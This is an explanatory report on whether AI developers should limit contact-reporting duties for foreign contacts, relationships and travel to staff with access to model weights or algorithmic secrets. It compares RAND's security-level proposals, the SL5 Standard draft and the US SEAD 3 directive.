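# Should only AI staff with access to model weights or algorithmic secrets have to report outside contacts?

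## What contact-reporting duties are and what they protect

A contact-reporting duty requires employees to tell their employer's security staff about certain dealings with outsiders, such as a stranger's questions about confidential work, a close tie to a foreign citizen or a private trip abroad. The US government places such duties on officials and contractors' staff who handle classified information. Some proposals for protecting advanced AI from foreign spies would extend them to employees of AI developers. These proposals raise the question of whether everyone at a company should have to report, or only the people with access to its most valuable secrets.

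### Weights and algorithmic secrets

An AI developer holds two assets that a foreign state might especially want. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train.

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. A thief who had the weights would need only a description of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run it, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company has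 a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the raw file, so the company can keep it on guarded servers, off every laptop, and let staff use the model through an interface that resists copying.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights and includes methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance. Although a stolen technique doesn't provide a working model, it gives a thief with enough computers, data and engineers an advantage in every model they later build.

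Some of these secrets run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences and can be just as valuable. Experts at the study's workshop pointed out that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same technique may be recorded in source code, documents and messages, and remembered by everyone who has worked on it. Employees who leave take that knowledge with them, sometimes without realizing the company considers it secret.

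Contact-reporting duties are one of the few defenses against elicitation, in which an intelligence officer steers an apparently innocent conversation, perhaps at a dinner after a conference, toward protected information. Security software can detect a large outgoing transfer from a server, but not a conversation like this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider AI researchers exposed to elicitation because people in their field value open discussion and because researchers may not know which details count as secret.

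Reporting duties also give weights some protection, because a spy can pressure the people who administer the servers. One method of extortion starts with an improper favor that the spy presents as trivial. The spy then reveals that the favor was a serious and perhaps illegal breach, and threatens to expose the victim unless they keep cooperating. If an employee reports the request before granting it, the spy has no breach to expose.

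### Compartments and need-to-know

Since a company cannot confine a technique to a server, it can try to limit how many people learn it. Under a need-to-know rule, people get only the information their work requires, whatever their rank or trustworthiness. A compartment is a defined set of sensitive information or systems that only people on an authorization list can access.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data. She wants to know how another team's secret training recipe performs with different mixes of data. At a company with no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. A spy can then get the recipe by breaking into the account of anyone in the channel.

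Under an informal need-to-know rule, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the recipe team. The team head sends a summary of how the results vary with the data, which is all she needs. Formal compartments add codewords, authorization lists and separate nondisclosure agreements. With these in place, a member of the recipe compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company's systems log its transfer. Someone who hacks or recruits Chen can then get the summary from her, but not the techniques.

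A compartment does not prevent its own members from revealing secrets, deliberately or by accident, and a reporting duty partly addresses that gap. If an employer wants to place duties only on people with access, the authorization list already identifies them.

### The life of a contact report

US rules for classified work set out most of the path a report takes, and an AI developer could copy much of it. Suppose a researcher at such a company agrees to a paid phone consultation with a firm she has never heard of. The caller asks first about the state of the industry, then about the settings of an unreleased training run. The pretext is realistic. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA (2026), which oversees security at US defense contractors, reported that foreign intelligence services exploit hiring and expert consultations to target companies with classified contracts.

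The researcher writes to her security team. SEAD 3, the US Security Executive Agent's directive for people with classified access or sensitive positions, lists what a report of attempted elicitation should contain: the date, the names of those involved, the method of contact, any electronic address, the type of information sought and the background. *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's working rules, would give her five days to report. A late report could lead to discipline or endanger her security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information.

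Nothing further happens unless she reports the call, because it came to her own phone and the company has no record of it. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, says security teams at defense contractors can likewise investigate only what somebody tells them. Any reporting duty relies on people who are willing to report. An employee already working for a foreign intelligence service will presumably stay silent, so most reports will come from loyal employees describing attempts to recruit them. The employer can penalize someone for not reporting a contact only if it can learn of the contact some other way.

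The security team then triages the report by checking whether the consulting firm exists, whether it has approached anyone else, what the researcher told the caller and which compartments she can enter. *Reporting requirements*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets the test for US contractors with classified work. A contact is suspicious if anyone, of any nationality, tries to gain unauthorized access to classified information or to elicit information from an employee with a clearance. It is also suspicious if it suggests that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit the employee.

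The team may then conclude that the caller was a genuine market researcher who asked clumsy questions, and close the case. It may advise the AI researcher to break off contact and tell her what a second approach could look like. If she has given something away, or if the caller seems to have a hold over her, it may suspend her access to a compartment while it investigates.

The last option is to refer the matter to the government. Contractors under the federal rule must promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of any actual, probable or possible espionage at their sites, even if they have already reported it by phone. They must also give a copy to the agency that supervises their security. An AI developer with no classified contracts would have to set its own threshold for calling the FBI.

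A private developer would also have to make its own decisions about employees' access, and it would have a commercial interest in keeping good employees at work. In the classified system, a government adjudicator makes these decisions when a report raises doubts about an employee. According to DCSA's *Maintaining Personnel Security Clearances*, the adjudicator either closes the report or asks for a partial investigation. Sometimes the employee has to complete the government's long security questionnaire again, and all access must stop if the agency does not receive the request within 30 days.

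Finally, the team files a record. One odd phone call proves little, but reports from three teams that name the same firm would suggest a campaign, and an employer can see that pattern only if it keeps its reports. The records will also contain private facts about employees and their acquaintances, so SEAD 3 requires agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties. It also requires them to analyze reports and share those of security concern with the responsible officials. *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), leaves both the investigation and the records to the agency that employs the person.

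### Three separate duties

The researcher's account of the phone call is a suspicious-contact report, which describes a single event in which someone seems to be seeking secrets, access or leverage. Many employees might never need to make one. The report takes a few minutes to write and is mostly about the stranger. Its purpose is to warn the company while the approach is still going on.

Now suppose the researcher falls in love with a foreign citizen. Nobody has asked her for anything, but rules like those in SEAD 3 would require her to make a relationship disclosure. This is a standing duty to declare ties, such as close foreign contacts, that could create a conflict or a means of coercion, even if nothing suspicious has happened. The directive covers continuing associations with foreign nationals that involve "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact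 with them that involves exchanging personal information. It exempts limited or casual public contact.

She would have to state her partner's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the relationship, how long it has lasted and how often they meet. After that, she would only have to report significant changes. This takes little paperwork, but it considerably intrudes on her privacy and that of her partner, who never agreed to work for the company. An employee who grew up abroad could have a long list of relatives and old friends to declare. In return, the security team learns where a foreign intelligence service might apply pressure before it tries.

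SEAD 3 requires a separate notice for foreign travel. Before a two-week private holiday abroad, the employee must submit an itinerary and, in most cases, wait for approval. The notice covers dates, carriers, passport details, foreign companions and any planned meetings with foreign citizens. The agency can refuse the trip if it finds the risk unacceptable. The employee must report any changes of route within five business days of returning. The security team can use the notice to brief the traveler beforehand and to ask about odd incidents afterwards.

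Each notice is routine, but the number of notices creates a burden. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, the Defense Department expected thousands of individual entries when the requirement to report foreign travel reached US contractors, who had more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites. It postponed the travel rule while DCSA built a tool for submitting entries in bulk. The contractor regulation took effect in February 2021, but travel reporting did not begin until August 2022.

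A company can adopt one of these duties without the others, and it can apply different duties to different staff. For example, it could ask its receptionists to report strangers who inquire about the research staff without also asking the receptionists who they live with.

### Who should have to report

Under an access-only duty, only people inside sensitive compartments must report. The leading proposals for AI are RAND's scales of security levels and the SL5 Standard, which covers the highest level. Both attach their strictest duties to access. A whole-workforce duty would bind every employee, because a hostile intelligence service can approach anyone. A two-tier duty would have everyone report suspicious contacts but require only people with sensitive access to disclose relationships. It doesn't settle who must give notice of travel, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would apply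 both their travel rules and their relationship reports only to staff with access to algorithmic secrets.

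## What the high-security proposals require, and of whom

The proposals grade an AI developer's security by the strongest attacker it could stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced this scale, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most professional hackers who look for easy targets. SL3 adds criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies. SL5 might stop most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes all measures from the levels below, so a measure that covers all employees at SL2 still covers them at SL5.

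RAND compiled its lists of measures from written sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of the experts worked at leading AI companies, but only two specialized in insider threats. RAND offered the lists as a rough tool for calibrating security and warned that they were not a standard. A phrase such as "all employees" therefore carries less weight in these lists than it would in a regulation, though it still shows how widely RAND meant a measure to apply.

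### Training and incident reporting

At SL1, new employees learn about passwords, remote work and multifactor authentication. SL2 does not aim to stop disloyal insiders, but it requires periodic security training for all employees, from receptionists to senior researchers. The training covers social engineering, or tricking people into giving away information or access, and includes guidelines for reporting suspicious activity. RAND describes these only as guidelines and specifies no penalty for failing to report.

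SL3 also addresses the threat from insiders. Its training teaches employees to recognize phishing and attempts to recruit or compromise them, and gives them clear guidelines for reporting anything suspicious. RAND preferred that the security team stage attacks to check whether employees report them. The training is for employees, "not necessarily only those with access", which allows a company to train everyone but doesn't quite require it. Since SL3 includes all of SL2, every employee would still get the general training and the reporting guidelines, and a company could at most restrict the extra lessons on recognizing an approach.

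Two other SL3 measures cover people without access. One is a security risk reporting program, which RAND did not limit to any group. It lets people report any risk to the company's leaders, who must have it investigated. The other is an insider threat program, which includes background checks on all employees. People with access to the weights or other sensitive systems also go through extensive screening every six months.

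The insider threat program trains employees to recognize and report suspicious behavior, including signs that a colleague may be a threat. RAND supported this with a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed concerning behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest. This is a reason to train widely, because someone can notice a colleague's odd behavior without access to the secrets the colleague is stealing. It supports contact-reporting duties less directly, since a contact report is about the employee's own dealings with outsiders. The figure also comes only from cases that ended in conviction, so it doesn't measure how often similar behavior is innocent.

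SL4 adds instructions for all employees on how, and to whom, to report suspected illegitimate access, including routes outside the company, such as going to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. Because the instructions cover only suspected illegitimate access, they would apply to an employee who saw an unauthorized person using a server that holds weights, while one who met an overly curious stranger at a dinner would rely on the broader guidelines from SL2 and SL3.

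SL4 also divides the insider threat program into two tiers:

- Employees with access to internal resources, such as the company network or its code, come under a program at least as strong as the National Insider Threat Policy, which the US government requires for handling classified data. At an AI company, this would probably include almost everyone with a work account.
- People with direct access to the weights come under a program comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. It involves some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

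The stricter tier could be small, because the SL3 measures, which SL4 inherits, allow at most 50 people to work with the weights directly on an isolated network and at most 20 to make copies. RAND's experts disagreed, however, about how far a company needs to cut the number of people with access.

The only personnel measure that SL5 adds is to give senior officials and people with access to sensitive materials security guards, counterintelligence support and other help that makes them harder to threaten or extort. RAND also wanted any system that holds the weights to have protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. US officials with access to such information must follow SEAD 3, but RAND applied the comparison to systems, and the specifications it cited are for secure buildings. None of RAND's five levels for weights lists a duty to disclose foreign relationships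 or private travel, though a company might adopt such duties by copying the government programs that RAND cited.

### Access agreements in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard spells out a duty to report foreign contacts. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. About 100 people work on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from leading AI companies and government specialists. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They thanked security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing but noted that the people they thanked do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

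The draft adds requirements to a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Four of these controls, PS-2, PS-3, PS-6 and PM-12, determine most of what employees must do or accept.

PS-2 requires a company to assign one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, to every position. SenL-1 means ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights inside a compartment. The company must review these assignments every year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly. Another control extends the levels to the staff of outside developers. In principle, a person's level determines which duties apply to them.

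PS-6 attaches those duties through access agreements, which people must sign before they get access:

- At SenL-1 and SenL-2, they sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them.
- At SenL-3, they also accept foreign contact reporting and restrictions on second jobs.
- At SenL-4, they also agree to give notice of travel and acknowledge that some operations need approval from two people.
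- At SenL-5, they also accept special protocols for custodians and restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

Employees sign the agreement again when their level changes, after a new screening, when the company updates it, or annually. Someone promoted from SenL-2 to SenL-3 would therefore start reporting foreign contacts as part of the new job.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft does not define "foreign contact reporting", which could mean suspicious-contact reports, relationship disclosures or both. If it meant only suspicious-contact reports, staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 would have no duty under their agreements to tell anyone about a suspected recruiter. That would fit poorly with RAND's version of SL5, which inherits guidelines for all employees on reporting suspicious activity. The phrase more plausibly means a standing duty to declare foreign ties, perhaps combined with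 a duty to report approaches.

### Disclosure and monitoring below SenL-3

Under PS-3 in version 0.1, staff at every level, even the lowest, must complete a "Private SF-86", a background disclosure packet modeled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The government form asks about relatives, foreign contacts and foreign travel, among other things, but the draft does not specify which questions the private version keeps. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private business may lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, it also interviews the employee and people who can vouch for them.

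The company rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shrinks to 13 months at SenL-5. Staff at the lowest level therefore disclose something at least once, and perhaps again at each new screening. SenL-2 and SenL-3 differ mainly in when staff disclose. Suppose a SenL-1 employee and a SenL-3 employee each begin a relationship with a foreign citizen a month after their screening. If the contact rule covers relationships, the SenL-3 employee has to report it while it is still new. The SenL-1 employee might not have to mention it for another 17 months, and then only if the packet includes a question about it.

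Monitoring also becomes more intensive at higher levels. Under PM-12, staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 face periodic criminal record checks and account audits, while the company intensively monitors how SenL-5 staff use compartmented systems. An insider threat team, which draws on the security, legal and human resources departments, can suspend someone's access when signs of risk appear. NIST's discussion of PM-12, which the draft reproduces, includes insider threat awareness training for employees and does not limit it to people with sensitive access.

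Version 0.1 is also deliberately incomplete, covering only measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as building secure facilities and setting up a system for vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well. Requiring all employees to report suspicious contacts would not take years to prepare, so its absence from this draft is only weak evidence that they oppose such a rule.

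### Who belongs in each level

Version 0.1 specifies what SenL-3 staff must do, but not exactly who they are. It leaves the definitions of the levels, the access criteria and the difficult cases to a separate SenL Framework Document, which the task force dates to November 2025. That document does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot work out how much of a company's staff would have to report foreign contacts.

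PS-2 gives only the general basis for the levels, which is access to "covered models and security-critical infrastructure". Covered models are those the company considers capable enough to need SL5 protection. It is unclear where this places a researcher who knows a secret training method thoroughly but cannot access the weights of any covered model. PS-2 does not mention algorithmic secrets, so its wording could place this researcher at SenL-2, with no duty to report foreign contacts. However, the draft elsewhere treats AI research that could help an adversary build comparable models as an asset that needs protection, so the framework document may place the researcher higher. The researcher's level matters because someone with this knowledge is exposed to elicitation.

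The highest level could also include more people than the word "custodian" suggests. The draft requires all work on a company's SL5 Network, which supports model development, training and internal use, to take place in physically hardened areas called Red Zones. Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone below SenL-5, including people at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log everything they do there. Read literally, these rules mean a researcher who works on the network every day needs either SenL-5 status or a permanent escort. A company would probably find it easier to raise many researchers to SenL-5. They would then have every duty in the standard, including limits on what they can do after leaving.

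A later working copy of the standard has different vetting rules. Its *About* page still has the version number 0.1 and the March date, but also lists an update on June 4, 2026. The copy is hosted outside the SL5 Task Force's own website, so the changes may not be final.

In the working copy, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* page no longer requires a disclosure packet at every level. It instead requires vetting for people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems that work directly with the weights. The vetting must be proportionate to that access, and a company could arrange it in either of two ways:

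- It could form a partnership with the government, which would investigate staff and decide whether to clear them. The SL5 Task Force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but it might require new legal authority. Anyone who gained classified access or a sensitive government position through the partnership would also come under SEAD 3, with its rules on foreign relationships and travel.
- It could use the SenL levels, which need no government participation. The intervals between screenings would stay the same as in the March version.

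The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, from the same working copy, keeps the five levels, with obligations that rise from a standard nondisclosure agreement to the protocols for custodians. The new wording therefore still grades obligations by access. Its main effect is to remove the clearest requirement in version 0.1 that staff without sensitive access disclose anything about their backgrounds, though the SenL Framework Document might still contain that requirement.

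Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to counter the adversary they model, which has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for a single operation. They also list as open questions how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether companies can lawfully monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. A duty written to cover the same job everywhere might therefore be hard to apply equally.

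### Relationships and travel at ISL4

RAND's later study of algorithmic secrets has the most explicit relationship rule of the three proposals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five Insight Security Levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as the scale for weights. Each level adds measures to the corresponding level for weights, so a company at ISL2 would still train all its employees to report suspicious activity.

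Most of the additions at the lower levels concern people who know algorithmic secrets. At ISL1, they sign nondisclosure agreements that explicitly cover those secrets. At ISL2, researchers with access must take training that warns them that adversaries might be trying to steal what they know. ISL2 also includes a channel, not limited to people with access, through which staff can report security concerns, including insider abuses, without fear of reprisal. ISL3 introduces formal compartments, and people with access learn how to report suspected violations of the compartment rules. The company also screens new hires for relevant roles and randomly checks how people with access handle sensitive material.

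ISL4, the level meant to stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, reaches much further into employees' private lives. Staff with access to "top sensitivity" algorithmic secrets must tell the company's insider-risk team about all relationships that could present conflicts or a risk of coercion. The other person's nationality doesn't matter, so an employee might have to disclose a spouse at a rival American company or a large debt to a friend. The rule leaves more to the employee's judgment than SEAD 3, which covers observable facts, such as a continuing bond of affection with a foreign citizen. Under ISL4, employees have to decide which of their relationships could be risky.

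The travel rule at ISL4 covers a larger group because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not add the "top sensitivity" condition to it. All staff with access to algorithmic secrets face restrictions on international travel and need prior approval, especially for high-risk destinations. A researcher with access only to less sensitive techniques might therefore need permission for a trip abroad but not have to declare a foreign partner.

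Staff who handle critical algorithmic secrets also come under insider-risk surveillance. The company combines records of when they enter buildings, their travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of their communications. A security team reviews significant departures from the normal pattern. An employer that relies on reporting duties often has no other way to learn of a contact, and surveillance could partly make up for this by revealing meetings that employees failed to report. An employer that limits surveillance to people with critical secrets would still depend on voluntary reports from everyone else.

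The SL5 Standard and RAND's ISL4 both grade these duties by access, but in different orders. In the SL5 Standard, foreign contact reporting begins at SenL-3 and travel notification at SenL-4, so more people report contacts than trips. At ISL4, more people need approval for trips than have to disclose relationships, which is the duty that intrudes most on their privacy. Neither the SL5 Standard nor RAND explains the choice.

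At ISL5, reporting is a small part of a much stricter set of measures. People need a government clearance or an equivalent check to see certain algorithmic secrets, and they cannot work on any such secrets remotely. The listed measures also include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It estimates what a company would probably need to protect a particular secret from a particular class of attacker, and leaves the company to decide whether that protection is worthwhile. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic secrets, and the ISL4 relationship rule would then apply to nobody. The study therefore does not recommend that every AI developer adopt relationship disclosure, even for its most trusted researchers.

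The ISL4 rules are based on expert judgment. Twenty experts took part in a workshop or answered its questions in writing, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. Three of the twenty had expertise in attacks by human spies. The experts agreed that personnel security was important and generally ranked attacks by human spies as their top concern. They disagreed about whether the benefits of the more disruptive measures justified the harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. These views give some support to strict duties at high security levels, but the researchers did not test whether limiting relationship disclosure to a small group works better than extending it.

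### How far each measure reaches

The table lists the main measures that affect employees. The SL levels come from RAND's study of weights, the SenL levels from version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, and the ISL levels from RAND's study of algorithmic secrets.

| Measure | Starts at | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Security training with guidelines for reporting suspicious activity | SL2 | All employees |
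| Training on how to recognize an approach | SL3 | Employees, not necessarily only those with access |
| Background checks | SL3 | All employees, with extra screening for people with access to weights or sensitive systems |
| Instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access | SL4 | All employees |
| Reliability program comparable to the one for nuclear weapons staff | SL4 | People with direct access to weights |
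| Nondisclosure agreement and monitoring acknowledgment | SenL-1 | All levels |
| Background disclosure packet | SenL-1 | All levels |
| Foreign contact reporting | SenL-3 | SenL-3 and above |
| Travel notification | SenL-4 | SenL-4 and above |
| Custodian protocols and limits after employment | SenL-5 | SenL-5 only |
| Training about attempts to steal secrets | ISL2 | Researchers with access to algorithmic secrets |
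| Protected channel for reporting security concerns | ISL2 | Staff generally |
| Travel restrictions and prior approval | ISL4 | Staff with access to algorithmic secrets |
| Insider-risk surveillance | ISL4 | Staff who handle critical algorithmic secrets |
| Relationship disclosure | ISL4 | Staff with access to top-sensitivity algorithmic secrets |

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), a proposal for US government policy by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, makes the same division. It proposes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency work with DCSA on screening AI personnel who have access to sensitive systems. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which the paper cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. It also calls for clear protocols that AI company personnel could use, whatever their level of access, to contact government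 agencies when they notice suspicious activity or receive threats.

Nevo also found that AI companies' public commitments in 2025 fell well short of these proposals. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and SL2 does not defend against insiders. OpenAI's plan for models with comparable risks included no specific security measures. Companies may have internal reporting rules that they do not publish.

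The texts clearly support basing the most intrusive duties on access, and they also support giving training and some way of reporting incidents to a much wider group. Together, RAND's two studies come close to a two-tier duty, because a company at ISL4 would give all employees guidelines for reporting suspicious activity and require only a few to disclose relationships. A guideline is weaker than a duty, but a company could make the guidelines binding on everyone without contradicting either study.

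The passages that set out these duties contain no argument against applying them to other staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state the relationship rule in one sentence, without explaining why it is limited to top-sensitivity secrets. Thiergart and colleagues list the duties for each SenL level in a short paragraph and refer readers to the framework document for the rest. The proposals show where experienced security specialists drew the line, but anyone defending an access-only duty has to supply the reasons for it.

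## The case for limiting duties to people with access

The strongest argument for an access-only duty has four premises:

- An employer should intrude on employees' private lives only in proportion to the harm they could do.
- People with access accept the duty in exchange for that access.
- A security team can properly review the reports of a small group.
- A narrow duty spares most employees the loss of privacy, puts off fewer recruits and exposes fewer people with family abroad to discrimination.

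The main precedent is SEAD 3, a US reporting directive based on similar reasoning. It isn't strictly limited to people with classified access, however, because it also covers people in sensitive positions.

### Intrusion in proportion to harm

Two employees might each have a brother in a country whose intelligence service wants their company's technology. One maintains the servers that hold the model weights, and the other writes advertisements. If both must disclose the brother, they give up the same amount of privacy. But the first disclosure protects the company far more, because an intelligence officer who threatened the first employee's brother might obtain the weights, while the second employee could offer little beyond gossip and introductions. Those can still help a spy, so this difference justifies a lighter duty for the second employee more easily than no duty at all.

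Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article about foreign employees of US AI companies, builds on the same premise. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreign persons access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone and kept its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US developers from the most advanced models.

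Just Security opposes exclusion by nationality, partly because about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It argues that companies should judge each person by their contacts and conduct, and look more closely the more harm the person's access would allow:

- Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government lists.
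- People who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities, would undergo a review of their ties to certain countries. The review would cover regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business interests.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face still closer scrutiny, which could include a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

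The middle test comes from a US arms-export rule under which nationality alone does not bar someone from defense technology.

The article is about employer checks, but its reasoning also applies to a reporting duty, which collects the same kinds of facts from employees themselves. Matching the level of intrusion to a person's access keeps the middle group small only if the company has already restricted access. At a company whose engineers use unreleased models in their daily work, that group could include most of the technical staff.

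Employees' own disclosures may matter more in California, where most leading developers are based. An employer there that commissions an outside investigation of an employee must disclose the investigation's nature and scope, obtain written consent and let the employee request a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it concerns. A company that does not run these checks has to rely more on what employees tell it.

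### The duty as part of an exchange

A researcher who asks to join a compartment can read its terms first and stay on another team if the work isn't worth them. Similarly, under SEAD 3, people who hold classified access or a sensitive position incur a "special and continuing security obligation" and can lose their eligibility if they fail to report. If the duty covered the whole workforce, a receptionist would have to take it on and would get nothing new in return.

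The exchange is less voluntary for a researcher whose specialty exists only inside compartments, because she would have to change fields or perhaps leave the industry to avoid the duty. Someone who already had access when the company introduced the rule would have to accept it or give up their current work. Under the second premise, an access-only duty is therefore fairer than a universal one, but people may not comply with it.

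### What SEAD 3 requires

The Director of National Intelligence signed SEAD 3 on December 14, 2016, according to ODNI's briefing on the policy, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. It took effect the following June, replacing various agency rules with a common minimum. It covers executive branch workers with classified access or sensitive positions, including contractors, consultants and holders of government grants. It also covers people with classified access in state and local government, private companies, and the staffs of Congress and the courts. The Security Executive Agent exempted the president, the vice president, members of Congress, federal judges and state governors. Some of these officials see very sensitive secrets, and they could do at least as much harm as the people who must report, so the exemptions presumably reflect their constitutional positions.

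Everyone the directive covers must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, a term that includes terrorist groups. They must also report close or continuing personal ties to foreign citizens, even if those ties are entirely online. Each agency makes its own rules for contacts that are part of someone's job.

The travel rule has several exceptions. Trips to US territories such as Puerto Rico do not count as foreign travel. Travelers have five business days to report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico. Someone who leaves in an emergency may tell a supervisor in person and complete the report after returning. Agencies can also relax the requirement for staff who often cross a border, and ODNI guidance allows them to list countries for which approval is automatic.

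Further duties depend on the level of access or the sensitivity of the position:

| Group | What its members must report |
|---|---|
| Everyone covered | Foreign contacts, private foreign travel, and worrying behavior by other covered people, such as unexplained wealth |
| People with Secret or Confidential access, or in the lowest grade of sensitive position | All of the above, plus foreign citizenship and passports, attempts at elicitation or blackmail, journalists' requests for classified information, arrests, bankruptcy, debts over 120 days late, and treatment for alcohol or drug problems |
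| People with Top Secret access, or in the two higher grades of sensitive position | All of the above, plus foreign businesses, bank accounts and property, votes in foreign elections, adoption of foreign children, windfalls of $10,000 or more, foreign roommates who stay over 30 days, live-in partners, and marriage |

Under SEAD 3, the duties that become stricter with access mostly concern money, household members and legal ties to other countries. The basic rules on foreign contacts and travel are the same for a clerk with Secret access and an analyst with Top Secret access. SEAD 3 therefore supports a threshold for reporting foreign contacts and travel, below which people report nothing. It gives less support to the finer grading in the SL5 Standard, where contact reporting begins one level below travel notification.

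The directive is also a good precedent for an access-only duty because even the duty to report attempted elicitation applies only to covered people. A cafeteria worker at a defense contractor, with no clearance and no sensitive position, has no duty under SEAD 3 to report that a stranger asked about the engineers upstairs. Agencies may add requirements to this national minimum.

The directive is weaker evidence that the approach works. It gives no figures on how many foreign operations such reports have exposed. ODNI's briefing supports the need for reporting with general warnings and a remark that in several past espionage cases, coworkers had noticed unusual behavior but didn't know how or to whom to report it. That remark is at least as good an argument for telling everyone where to report.

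### Sensitive positions without classified access

A "sensitive position" under SEAD 3 is one whose holder could cause "a material adverse effect on national security", whether or not that person sees classified information. ODNI lists three grades of sensitive position, based on how much damage the holder could do. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, says the directive covers many of its employees because they have classified access or hold a sensitive position.

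The directive's underlying test is therefore potential harm, and access to secrets is the most common way to meet it. Some employees of an AI developer would meet it without needing to see any weights or training methods. The person who maintains the authorization lists could add a spy to a compartment, an administrator of the login system could open an account for a spy, and a member of the insider threat team could close the file on a suspicious colleague.

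A strict access-only duty would leave these employees out, even though the first premise requires including them. The simplest fix is to count control over other people's access as access. But the company could then no longer identify everyone who must report from its compartment lists. It would have to judge each position, as US agencies do, and each category it added would make the group larger.

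### The volume problem in cleared industry

US defense contractors found a broad reporting duty hard to carry out when SEAD 3's travel rule began to cover their more than one million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities.

The Defense Department postponed the rule by a year after contractors complained about the burden of submitting every trip separately, according to the Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (2021). One commenter had written that reporting travel and foreign contacts would be impractical for large companies unless they could upload reports in bulk. The department agreed but could not change its computer system before the original deadline.

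DCSA says employees must still report each trip to their company's security officer under the usual deadlines, but the company can report the trips to the government in batches, at most 30 days apart. Suspicious events follow a separate process. Under DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting and Activities Checklist* (2022), an employee who meets a foreign intelligence officer or notices something odd during a trip must tell the security officer as soon as possible after returning. The officer then files a report and arranges a debriefing with DCSA.

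This episode gives the third premise only partial support. The volume of reports did delay a reporting duty by a year, but the problem was entering the data, and better software largely solved it. These documents contain no evidence that investigators missed a hostile approach because they had too many itineraries to read. The duty also already applied only to people with clearances, and there were still over a million of them, so an access-only rule keeps the volume low only where few people have access.

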